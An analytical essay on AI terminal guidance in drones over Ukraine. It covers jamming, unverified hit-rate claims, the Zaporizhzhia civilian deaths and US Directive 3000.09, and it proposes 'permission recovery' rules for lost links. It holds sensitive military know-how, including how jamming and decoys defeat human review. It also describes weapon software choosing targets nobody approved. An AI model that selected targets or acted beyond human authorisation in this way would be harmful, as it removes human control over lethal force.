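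Video that Russian forces reportedly intercepted from a Ukrainian drone shows the pilot's role in terminal guidance. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*, the signal drops out several times early in the recording. At 0:56 the screen shows that the drone is awaiting target confirmation, and at 1:02 the drone locks on and the message changes from "Aim" to "Attacking". Confirmation took about six seconds, less than a third of the 20 seconds that the running example allows for one look. The pilot may have studied the target beforehand, so the video is weak evidence of how carefully anyone chose it.

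If the link fails before the pilot has marked a target, the software has nothing to track. Terminal guidance therefore helps only against jamming that starts late in the flight.

### Holding a course, tracking and searching

News reports use "AI drone" for at least three functions, which differ in what the human has to supply.

| Function | What the human supplies | What the software does without a link | If the target drives off |
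|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a course | A direction, speed and height | Keeps flying the same way | The drone misses |
| Tracking a marked object | One particular object | Follows that object's appearance | The drone follows it |
| Searching for a class | An area and a type of object | Chooses an object and attacks it | The drone may choose another |

Besides tracking, VGI-9 has a cruise control that keeps the drone's height, speed and direction constant when jamming interrupts the flight, until the drone has crossed the jammed area. On video, this simple function can look more advanced than it is. The War Zone's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way* examines two early clips that a Ukrainian activist presented as almost independent attacks. Both targets were stationary, so an autopilot that only held its last course could have produced the same result.

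Videos from Russia's Lancet attack drone are ambiguous too. They show the words "target locked" and a box that moves with the target. Breaking Defense notes that this tracking requires some object recognition, but that the software may only have been highlighting the target for a human who was still steering.

In a Russian attack on 6 July 2026, a drone's software appears to have searched for the target itself. The small drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), citing a New York Times investigation, reports that operators had directed the drone towards the station. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* adds that the software then chose the exact target, probably propane tanks, though the drone hit the wall of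 a nearby building.

Ukrainian specialists found no antennas for remote control, but a drone on a pre-programmed route would not need them either. The stronger evidence is the code in an unencrypted module, which experts say was trained to recognise such tanks. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS says that, if the findings are confirmed, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind.

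The boundary between tracking and searching is less clear than the table suggests. Pavlov and Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, quote a pilot with the call sign Mex, whose software is trained to recognize cars and motorcycles. If he places a point 2 to 3 km out during the approach, the software moves it onto the car. This only corrects his aim when there is one car on an empty road, but when three cars are close together, the software may determine which one the drone attacks.

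Ukraine's defence ministry said in June 2026 that operators fly long-range drones to a designated grid square, where onboard systems take over, recognise military equipment and assign a tracking marker automatically (Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*). The article doesn't mention a human confirming the marker. But Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, says that all deployed systems keep significant human involvement, especially in choosing the target (El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*). Both statements could be true if an operator approves the marker whenever the link allows it.

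### Where the 80% hit rate comes from

The claim that terminal guidance hits about 80% of the time goes back at least to Makarchuk's 2024 interview with Reuters. He said that most FPV units hit their targets 30% to 50% of the time, and that new pilots could manage as little as 10%. He predicted that AI-operated drones could reach around 80%. Unlike the figures for manual flying, which described what units were achieving, the 80% was a forecast by an official whose organisation promotes the technology.

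Reports soon began to present the forecast as a result. *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a late-2024 Reuters story carried by the Christian Science Monitor, says early tests found automated drones far more likely to hit their targets. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), a summary of a Forbes article, says that by March 2025 developers were claiming an 80% hit rate for their own products. DroneXL (2026), citing the New York Times, gives a rate of over 70% for Schmidt's drones. Public test data behind any of these figures are hard to find.

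The size of the improvement depends on which pilots the software is compared with. CSIS calls the increase from 10–20% for manual drones to 70–80% for self-steering ones a three- to fourfold gain, though the gain between the midpoints of those ranges is fivefold. But operators also told CSIS that highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%, which would make the gain about twofold.

Some users dispute even that. The commander of the Typhoon drone unit told Forbes that a skilled pilot with well-configured equipment can match 80%. His unit had tested the software a couple of times with inconclusive results, because the target had to stand out clearly from its background. Technicians who work with such weapons told The New York Times that they tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons controlled by skilled people. These users have less to gain from a high figure than the manufacturers do, but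 a unit of good pilots may underrate software that mainly helps beginners.

Jajcay's figures from 2024 and 2025 allow a rough estimate of how much terminal guidance could help. His team's drones hit the target in 53% of sorties, including those where the warhead then failed, and enemy jamming brought down the drone in another 31%. If terminal guidance had saved every jammed drone and all of them had hit, the hit rate would have been 84%. If half of the jammed drones had lost the link before the pilot could mark a target, it would have been about 69%. A rate near 80% is therefore possible only if nearly all the jamming comes after the pilot has marked the target.

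Whether a human can mark the target before the link is lost depends on where the jammers are. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 m, and a drone that locks on from farther away can fly through the jamming. Other jammers cover much larger areas. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who said that Russian jammers along the front line, rather than near the target, made it difficult to keep contact with drones after launch.

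### How common terminal guidance has become

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither side had yet used such drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer that had tested the technology for almost two years called it "raw". It worked fairly well on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but quadcopters had trouble getting within range of a target and following moving ones. Both armies meanwhile put more effort into fibre-optic drones, which they could produce in large numbers without waiting for the software to improve.

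Reports from later in 2025 describe wider use. In October, DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) called last-mile targeting "fairly standard" on Ukrainian FPV drones. Pavlov and Hunder wrote in November that Ukraine had introduced dozens of such systems, some installed in thousands of drones. By the end of the year, NORDA Dynamics had supplied front-line units with more than 50,000 of its Underdog modules. But The New York Times found that drones under full human control were still far more common.

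Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as use. A pilot with a module can still fly the whole attack by hand, so the number of modules delivered is a poor measure of how many attacks they guided. Forbes estimated in early 2025 that Lancet crews used their lock-on function in about a third of attacks. In August 2026 Zhluktenko said that many Ukrainian drones had a target lock, which pilots found useful because they often lost the signal just before impact. Terminal guidance is no longer experimental in Ukraine, but public sources do not establish what share of attacks use it.

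Lock-on ranges have also grown. Early Underdog modules could steer an attack from 400 m, and by summer 2025 the fifth version of the software reached 2,000 m. The ministry's figure of 200 km for AI-guided strikes is the target's distance behind the front, not the lock-on range.

### Review moves earlier and stops at the mark

With terminal guidance, the operator has to answer a referral before the link is lost. In the running example, the drone flags the launcher from 1,680 m. Suppose a strong jammer beside the launcher cuts the link when the drone is 1 km away, close to the distance at which a jammer with ten times the drone's power blocked the operator's answer. The drone takes 24 seconds to fly the 680 m to that point. Packing the picture, looking at it once and sending the answer take 22 seconds of that, which leaves 2 seconds for the downlink, just enough for a 12.5 kB crop.

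The operator's approval is the only human decision, and once the operator gives it, the drone flies the last kilometre in about 36 seconds without review. If the software detects something odd at 500 m, the operator cannot review it because the link is lost.

The unreviewed interval is longer when the link fails farther from the target. The figures in the table are based on assumed speeds of 28 m/s for the drone, 1.4 m/s for a person walking and 50 km/h for a vehicle.

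| Where the link fails | Unreviewed interval | A person walks | A vehicle drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m, the edge of a portable jammer's range | 11 s | 15 m | 150 m |
| 1 km, the running example | 36 s | 50 m | 500 m |
| 2 km, Underdog's longest reported lock | 71 s | 100 m | 1 km |
| 3 km, the reach claimed for ZIR, another Ukrainian module | 107 s | 150 m | 1.5 km |

A longer lock range also means that the human decides from a poorer picture. The analogue camera in the previous example, with 576 lines and a 60-degree view, covers 2 m of ground per line at 1 km, so the launcher, which is 2.5 m high, fills little more than one line. By Johnson's figures, the operator needs about 13 lines for an even chance of identifying its type. This camera provides that many at about 95 m, just over 3 seconds before impact. Enlarging part of the image on the screen adds no detail unless the camera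 itself can zoom.

This fits the Ukrainian manufacturer's complaint that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 m. CSIS reports much longer ranges, 1 km on average in combat and up to 2 km in the best conditions. Better cameras may explain part of the difference, and the longer figures probably rely on manufacturers' accounts. A pilot who marks something from 1 km with a cheap camera needs another source to identify it. At Borysivka, for example, a surveillance drone had already found the warehouses.

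The operator can sometimes see the target after losing the ability to send commands. In the running example, a jammer next to the launcher blocks the uplink well before the downlink, so still images may keep arriving during those 36 seconds. The operator could see a bus pull up beside the launcher and be unable to call off the attack.

### What can go wrong after the mark

The tracker may switch to another object. Tracking software searches each new frame for the area that best matches the marked target. If smoke or a tree hides a truck for a moment, the best match may be something else. Footage from January 2024 shows a Lancet locking on to an armoured vehicle, then turning away at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. The drone could equally have turned towards a house.

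NORDA's demonstration for The New York Times avoided most of these difficulties. For half an hour, its drone repeatedly dived at a moving car, however the driver turned. The drone flew in daylight over open fields, and the car moved slowly with no other traffic around. The demonstration is good evidence that a tracker can follow a lone vehicle, but only weak evidence that it could follow one in a convoy or on a village street.

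A civilian may also approach the target after the pilot has marked it. Someone 50 m away can walk to the launcher in 36 seconds. Even a tracker that works perfectly can then steer the drone into that person, because it only locates the launcher in the picture. *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi* quotes the Austrian colonel Markus Reisner, who says that a human pilot, unlike an algorithm, can hesitate or change their mind at the last moment.

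The last kind of error is a target that turns out to be a decoy. The drone's camera gets its sharpest view of the decoy's seams and ropes in the final seconds, when no human can see the video. Terminal guidance adds little to the crew's losses in this case, because an ordinary radio drone that loses its link on the way to a decoy is usually wasted too. The greater risk is to whatever is next to the decoy, since an enemy may place one near homes or in a farmyard.

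### Whether onboard rules can replace the human

Software could apply some of the checks an operator would make. It could abandon the attack if the tracker's confidence fell below a threshold, if the target left a permitted area or if too much time had passed since the operator marked the target. It could also check for impossible movement. A truck at 80 km/h moves less than 1 m between frames at 25 frames per second, so a mark that jumps 10 m between frames has almost certainly moved to something else. This test would miss a tracker that drifts slowly from a truck to its shadow.

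Detecting bystanders is harder. Suppose, using invented figures, that a civilian comes too close in 20 out of 1,000 attacks, and that the software recognises this 80% of the time but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the other attacks. It would stop 16 of the 20 dangerous attacks, miss 4 and cancel 49 legitimate ones, so only about a quarter of the cancellations would be correct. When drones cost a few hundred dollars each, losing 49 legitimate attacks seems acceptable if it prevents 16 attacks on bystanders, but a crew that keeps losing good targets might switch the check off. Real performance could also be much worse, since people are hard to recognise in coarse pictures.

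Software might also recognise a decoy as the weapon gets closer. The Ukrainian ministry claims that its systems can use shape, surface texture and heat to distinguish decoys from real equipment. CSIS repeats the claim in general terms but also lists decoys among the main problems for automatic recognition. If a decoy has fooled the software once, similar software may well make the same mistake on a second check. A closer picture gives it a better chance of spotting the decoy, provided designers have trained it on close views of decoys.

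Rules that can only cancel an attack never add a target, so a human has approved every attack that goes ahead. Automatic reacquisition, in which software tries to find a target it has lost, does not guarantee this. UNN describes reacquisition as an important use of computer vision when jamming interrupts control. Software that searches within a few metres for the same truck is probably continuing the pilot's attack, but if it may accept any similar truck within a kilometre, it is choosing a new target.

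Public descriptions of fielded systems cover pilot overrides in much more detail than automatic cancellation. NORDA's test pilot broke off each dive just before impact, and a VGI-9 pilot can adjust the final approach. Both actions need a working uplink, which jamming may already have cut. Automatic cancellation also cannot replace every human judgement, because software can measure whether a truck has moved but is poorly suited to recognising that its crew is trying to surrender.

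### Whether an earlier mark counts as human control

The Borysivka case supports the view that it does. Two people examined the building, compared it with a map and agreed to attack, and the software only flew the drone there. Nobody can recall a bullet or an artillery shell either, and a long-range shell may fly for more than half a minute. Without terminal guidance, the realistic alternative is often worse than live control, because a drone that loses its link may fall or fly straight on and could hit anyone in its path.

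A drone that tracks a marked target differs from a shell because it follows an object, whereas a shell lands on or near a place the gunner chose. If a marked truck drives from an open field into a village, the drone follows it. The pilot did approve the attack, but approved it for a truck in an open field, and that decision may no longer make sense when the truck is beside a school.

Ukraine's official position is that a human must make any decision to strike. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that the defence ministry's rules ban full autonomy and require a person to check the target late in an interception. Small Wars Journal describes a stricter rule that prohibits AI in the final stage. That would forbid terminal guidance, which the ministry openly promotes, so UNITED24 Media's version is more plausible. Under that version, it is still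 unclear whether a check made 36 seconds before impact, just before the link fails, is late enough.

Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, goes further and calls the idea of a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument". He says operators are under constant pressure to defer to the speed and authority of AI. His objection applies to terminal guidance when software suggests what to mark. A speaker quoted by RFE/RL's Ukrainian service in October 2026 praises software that detects a target from a kilometre away and draws a box around it when the pilot may not see it. A pilot who confirms that box is mostly trusting the software. Hoskins's objection is much weaker when people found the target themselves, as at Borysivka.

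Other critics worry that last-mile guidance will lead to autonomous target selection, which Peter Asaro of the Stop Killer Robots campaign calls "a moral line that should not be crossed". The Fourth Law told CSIS that last-mile guidance is the first of five steps towards full autonomy. Later steps include software that identifies targets by itself, and the company hopes pilots will eventually need only to launch the drone and assign it a point on the map. Another Ukrainian company, X-Drone, has already trained software to find a stationary target such as an oil tank and hit it without a pilot.

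A drone that tracks a target marked by a human uses much of the same hardware as one that selects its own. It already has a camera, a computer and software that can steer it into a marked truck. A developer can make it select trucks itself by adding a truck detector and removing the request for confirmation. Nazar Bigun, who co-founded NORDA, told The New York Times, "I think we created the monster", although he considers the work necessary for Ukraine's defence.

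Machines that select targets well are still difficult to build. A captain in the Khartia brigade, which flew the Borysivka attack, compared the task to climbing the Empire State Building and said developers were only on the first floor. But an army that tolerates mistakes can use such machines before their software is reliable, as the deaths in Zaporizhzhia suggest.

Whether a mark amounts to human control depends on what the pilot could see and what the software may do afterwards. If the pilot has identified a tank in an empty field and the link fails 300 m away, little is likely to change in the remaining 11 seconds, and the decision is still recognisably human. The case for human control is much weaker if the pilot marks a suspected decoy from 1 km on a coarse picture, because the pilot has approved the target without resolving the doubt that caused the referral. If the software may replace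 a lost target with a similar one, the pilot has approved only a type of target, and the software selects which one to attack.

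## What a weapon may do while the link is down and after it returns

A drone's designers decide beforehand what it will do if it loses contact with its operator. It can hold its course, circle, fly home, land, finish an attack that a human has approved, or look for a target of its own. Only the last option leaves the choice of target to software. US policy has addressed that option since 2012.

### The US rule of 2012

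The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of Directive 3000.09, set a design requirement for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles. If communications failed or degraded, the weapon was not to select and engage by itself any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

In the running example, a drone could attack the launcher after the jamming began if its operator had already approved the attack. A drone still waiting for an answer could not attack, and neither drone could switch to a second launcher nearby.

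The clause set a condition for ordinary approval but did not ban weapons that failed to meet it. Such a weapon could still go ahead if two under secretaries of defence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved it before formal development and again before fielding. In DARPA's CODE tests of 2018, aircraft engaged new targets without communications, which was the behaviour the clause addressed. Those were research flights, but a service that wanted to field the same behaviour would have needed the senior approvals.

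### What changed in 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the first version, omits the clause, but its definitions preserve much of the clause's effect. A semi-autonomous weapon is still one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. If designers add a mode in which the weapon selects targets itself after losing the link, it counts as having an autonomous mode, and three senior officials normally have to approve it at each of the two stages.

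The word "intended" is the weaker point. The 2012 clause prohibited certain behaviour, planned or accidental, when communications failed. The 2023 text covers accidents under a general duty to minimise failures. Its glossary lists jamming, degraded communications and decoys among the causes of failure, and describes minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. The Pentagon therefore has more latitude to accept a weapon that occasionally carries out unintended engagements when jammed.

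Another duty became stricter. Under the 2012 version, a weapon that could not complete an engagement in the time its commander intended had to end it or "seek" further operator input before continuing. The 2023 version adds the geographic area and other constraints, and replaces "seek" with "obtain". A jammed drone can seek input by transmitting a request that nobody receives, but it cannot obtain any, so it has to end the engagement once it reaches one of its limits. It is unclear whether the drafters changed the verb for this reason.

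Losing the link does not trigger this duty by itself. Suppose a commander allows an attack on one launcher inside a 2 km square until 14:00, and jamming begins at 13:40. The drone is still within its limits and may continue an approved attack, but it must break off at 14:00, or earlier if the launcher leaves the square. It can check its clock and position without the link, provided its navigation works. If the commander had also required a working link, the jamming alone would have ended the attack. The commander's conditions therefore matter at least as much as the directive.

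A selected target can be a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class or model of tank. An operator who tells a drone to attack any launcher in an area has therefore not selected a target, and the drone is an autonomous weapon. A weapon that tracks a marked target remains semi-autonomous. So does a missile that finds its target after launch, if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the missile's sensor will detect only what the operator selected. The case that Just Security describes, in which a tank formation scatters before a swarm arrives, is harder to classify, and the swarm cannot check with an operator once the link is down.

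Some weapons are allowed to select targets without the senior approvals. Most of them defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones, attack only equipment, and have an operator who can intervene. The 2023 version extends this exemption to networked defence, where the weapon is some distance from the base it protects. If the connection to such a weapon fails, the operator can no longer intervene, but the design still fits the definition.

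The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles or to munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example over a wire. It therefore does not restrict a surveillance drone that keeps flying through jamming, and it probably does not cover an FPV drone on a fibre-optic cable.

Neither version bans autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service reports that a growing number of states and campaign groups want them regulated or banned. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, covers these waivers.

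### The update that has not appeared

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until 3 September and required a review every year after that. No revised directive appeared to be public by early December. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), published on 16 September, still treated the 2023 version as the rule in force. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a text it has not released, so the 2023 version is the best public guide for now. The memorandum also orders a classified annex, so part of the policy may stay secret.

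The memorandum contains no rule on lost links, and its general principles conflict on the subject. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor and correct their operation and outcomes. Nobody can monitor or correct a drone while its link is jammed. But the memorandum also requires systems to be robust enough to keep performing outside their intended conditions, and it tells agencies to ensure that no adversary can disable or degrade a system that US forces depend on. A drone that stops attacking whenever it is jammed could be described as one an adversary can disable. A revised directive could favour either principle, and the choice need not be permanent, because CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive is on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

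Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned the speed of the update in a letter of 12 June. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and warned that adversaries might trigger incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. Both concerns are greater when the link is down. A drone out of contact cannot receive word that friendly troops have moved into its area, and an enemy who knows how it behaves when jammed can choose when to trigger that behavior.

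In April 2026 the Pentagon also approved, with less publicity, a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, the procedures US forces use to decide what to fire at. Bloomberg News reviewed the unreleased text, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries its account. The doctrine says that a human initiates actions in current systems, and it envisages future systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. It adds that US forces may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems", and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas that need clear ethical guidelines.

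The doctrine's stated reasons are the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI, which would apply even with a perfect link. But if a jammer cuts the link, a system that was acting under human monitoring will act alone unless its designers have programmed it to stop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, but this describes present practice, and the new chapter concerns the future.

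### Ukraine and the United Nations

Under Ukraine's stated policy, a human decides every strike and checks the target late in an interception. Read strictly, the policy means an interceptor that loses its link before the check must abandon the attack. The defence ministry's description of its long-range drones doesn't mention this check, so it is uncertain how Ukrainian crews apply the policy when jamming begins.

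Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) notes that they met there again in early March 2026. In 2023 the expert group that holds these talks adopted by consensus a report recommending limits, where necessary, on the types of target a weapon can engage and on the duration, area and scale of its operation. The recommendations are not binding, but they are relevant to lost links because a weapon can keep to these limits without a radio, whereas human supervision ends when the link fails.

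### Permission recovery

Most of these rules concern the moment when the link fails, but its return is also dangerous. Burak Oktenli's 2026 proposal for permission recovery covers both. Under it, a weapon's permissions shrink as soon as the evidence supporting them degrades. They return only either after good evidence has lasted for some time and a second source has corroborated it, or after an operator gives fresh input.

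The rules for losing and regaining permission to attack differ because a drone that loses permission too early may miss a target, which someone can often attack later, while one that regains it too early may kill a bystander. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19°C and off above 21°C uses a related idea to avoid switching constantly around 20°C.

Corroboration matters because a restored link may carry forged messages, and even a clear picture may show a decoy. A second picture from the same camera provides little corroboration.

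The "or" in the proposal should not apply in every case. If an operator has approved an attack on a particular launcher, steady evidence that it is the same launcher in the same surroundings can reasonably restore that approval after a short interruption. If nobody has approved the target, good evidence cannot replace that approval. A drone that needed only evidence from its own sensors to get permission to attack would be an autonomous weapon under the US definition. After an input is flagged, only the operator should be able to restore permission, because the machine's own checks caused the doubt.

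### How pulsed jamming makes permissions flicker

A jammer can switch on and off. In the timeline below, an operator has approved an attack on a launcher alone in a field, and the drone is circling into position when the jamming starts. The third column shows a simple design that restores the old permission whenever the link returns. The fourth shows permission recovery with a waiting period of 10 seconds, a figure invented for this example.

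| Time after approval | Event | Simple design | Permission recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The drone receives the approval | May attack | May attack |
| 5 s | Jamming starts | May only track | May only track |
| 10 s | A bus stops beside the launcher | May only track | May only track |
| 12 s | Jamming stops | May attack | May only track; the 10-second count starts |
| 15 s | Jamming starts again | May only track | May only track; the count returns to zero |
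| 22 s | Jamming stops for good | May attack | May only track; the drone sends a new picture |
| 46 s | The operator's new answer arrives | May already have attacked | Follows the new answer |

Under the simple design, the drone regains permission to attack for three seconds while the bus is beside the launcher. Three seconds is long enough to release a bomb. A drone that has to dive into its target needs more time, but jamming at 15 seconds could interrupt the dive halfway, leaving the drone close to the ground with no clear instruction.

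With permission recovery, the drone sends a new picture at 22 seconds. It takes 24 seconds to pack and send a small crop, have the operator look at it once, and send the answer back, so the answer arrives at 46 seconds. If the field had stayed empty and a second sensor had confirmed it, the 10-second count would have ended at 32 seconds, and the drone could have acted on the original approval without requesting approval again.

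If an operator approves an attack on an object in an empty field and a bus then arrives, the approval must not carry over, because the operator never considered the bus. The drone should therefore store the approval with the object, its position, the picture the operator saw and an expiry time. When the link returns, the drone can compare the present scene with the stored picture. The software may miss the bus, so the approval needs an expiry time even if the comparison finds no change.

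A delayed message can cause the same mistake. A radio may hold the operator's "yes" while the channel is jammed and deliver it when the channel clears. If the message carries only the target's label, the drone could treat a decision from half a minute ago as a new one. A time limit in the message prevents this, as long as the clocks at both ends are synchronized.

The 10-second count for recovering permission makes jamming easier, because an enemy can stop it from ever finishing with one short pulse every 10 seconds. If each pulse lasts half a second, the jammer transmits 5% of the time, uses little power and is harder to find. Fresh operator input can get around this if the radios reconnect quickly after each pulse. A small crop takes 2 seconds to send, which fits easily into the 9.5-second gap between pulses, and the answer can return in a later gap. The waiting period should therefore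 apply only to the drone's own evidence, and a verified answer from the operator should take effect immediately.

Once contact is steady, the drone should also send a record of what it saw and did, which may be the only evidence of what happened while the link was down. At a congressional hearing covered by Military Times, the military ethicist Joseph Chapa urged policymakers to ask whether a system's decisions can be audited afterwards. Someone has to examine the record, but the Pentagon's inspector general reported in May 2026 that the programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and the funding for its data platform, and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

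### Whether a weapon without a link should choose a target

One argument for letting a weapon choose its own targets while the link is down is that jamming is most likely where the fighting is hardest, so a weapon that needs an operator's answer is least useful there. Some threats, such as a missile approaching a ship, may leave no time to restore a link, and US policy already lets supervised weapons select targets in such cases. The alternative to an autonomous drone may also be artillery fire across the whole field, which is even less able to hit a launcher while sparing a bus. According to the Congressional Research Service, some US military leaders also argue that the United States may have to build such weapons if its rivals do.

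A human may be unable to answer while the link is down, but it doesn't follow that the software's answer is good enough. Jammed cases are likely to be harder than average, because an enemy who wants a decoy to look valuable can put a jammer beside it. Suppose the software accepts every real launcher and 60% of decoys. If a tenth of the apparent launchers it examines are decoys, about 6% of those it accepts are fake. If jamming is a sign of deception and half are decoys, about 38% of those it accepts are fake. Chapa also told the hearing that small changes in the input can greatly change the output of statistical AI. The case for autonomy is therefore strongest against distinctive targets with few civilians nearby, such as incoming missiles, and weak against suspicious launchers in populated areas.

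Those who want a legal requirement for a human decision reply that a department can change its own policy too easily. Human Rights Watch called on governments to strengthen safeguards urgently after the Pentagon rejected limits set by the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let its products be used in fully autonomous weapons. The history of Directive 3000.09 supports this concern. The 2023 revision dropped the clause on lost communications, officials can waive the senior review, and the president ordered the next revision within 90 days. A law would be harder to change and would give a crew under pressure a clear answer. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* covers a committee's draft of the next defence bill, which would put human judgement and responsibility into law.

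The effect of such a law would depend heavily on its wording. If it required a human to be in contact at the moment of impact, it would outlaw guided missiles that armies have used for decades, along with drones that track a marked target. If it required a human to select each target, it would permit both weapons but still prohibit a jammed drone from searching for a new target. The second version would in effect turn the 2012 clause into law and extend it to more weapons. It would need an exception for missile defences, and it could not guarantee careful decisions. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the same hearing, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control."

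A middle position is that commanders can authorize attacks before the link fails, within limits of place, time and target type. They then decide earlier, and about a situation instead of a single object. A commander who knows that a stretch of sea contains only warships can judge the risk before launch, perhaps better than an operator who has 20 seconds to examine a blurred, cropped image. The limits also keep working during jamming.

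The tighter the commander's limits are, the more protection they give. Suppose the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 200 for a launcher. If two civilian vehicles pass through a closed military area during a 10-minute mission, the expected number of false matches is 0.01. If a drone with the same software searches a district for two hours and encounters 600 civilian vehicles, the expected number is three.

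US policy permits this kind of authority but does not treat it as target selection by an operator, since "any launcher in this square" is a class of targets. The weapon therefore needs the senior approvals unless an exemption applies. The limits also do not exclude decoys, because a decoy launcher inside the square before the deadline satisfies all of them. Prior authority should therefore exclude any input that the machine's checks have flagged as doubtful, since that is no longer the case the commander approved in advance. If the link is down when an input is flagged, the drone should not fire.

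### The sanctuary objection

If drones do not attack new targets when jammed, an enemy who learns this can protect each launcher by placing a jammer beside it, so the rule encourages jamming. NSPM-11's demand that no adversary be able to disable US systems gives this objection to holding fire official support. The 2023 directive also lends it some support, since its glossary states that minimising failure does not mean "never engaging targets".

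The sanctuary grows with the operator's distance from the drone. In the running example, a jammer with ten times the drone's power blocks the operator's answer within about 1.1 km, an area of roughly 4 km². If the operator were 50 km away instead of 10, the same jammer would block the answer within about 5.5 km, an area of roughly 100 km². A relay closer to the drone would shrink the area again. The objection is therefore modest for short-range drones but much more serious for those that search far behind the front.

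The main reply is that a drone forbidden to attack can still navigate, keep the launcher in view, record it from several sides and follow it if it drives away. It can withdraw to request approval again, or a second drone can carry the pictures out. An attack that a human approved before the jamming can also continue if the approval is still valid, so jamming protects only targets that nobody has approved. The jammer is also a strong radio source, so other sensors can locate it and a commander can order another weapon to destroy it.

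The opposite rule, letting drones choose their own targets whenever they lose the link, would also reward jamming, because an enemy could remove the human reviewer by switching on a jammer. It could then place a decoy beside a school or near its opponent's own troops and wait for the drone to attack it. Gallego warned about this kind of deliberate manipulation. Holding fire can mean losing a target, but it doesn't let the enemy use the drone against people its operators meant to spare.

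A drone that only observes cannot stop a launcher that is about to fire. A real launcher may shoot and leave within minutes, before any drone can fly out of the jamming and back. Some launchers will escape, and their rockets may kill people. A commander can reduce the loss by having targets approved before the drones enter the jammed area, by placing relays closer, or by using the drone's track to direct another weapon under a human's orders. The expected loss is also smaller than it looks if some of the launchers flagged as suspicious are decoys. If half are, then half of the attacks that the rule prevents would have destroyed nothing of value.
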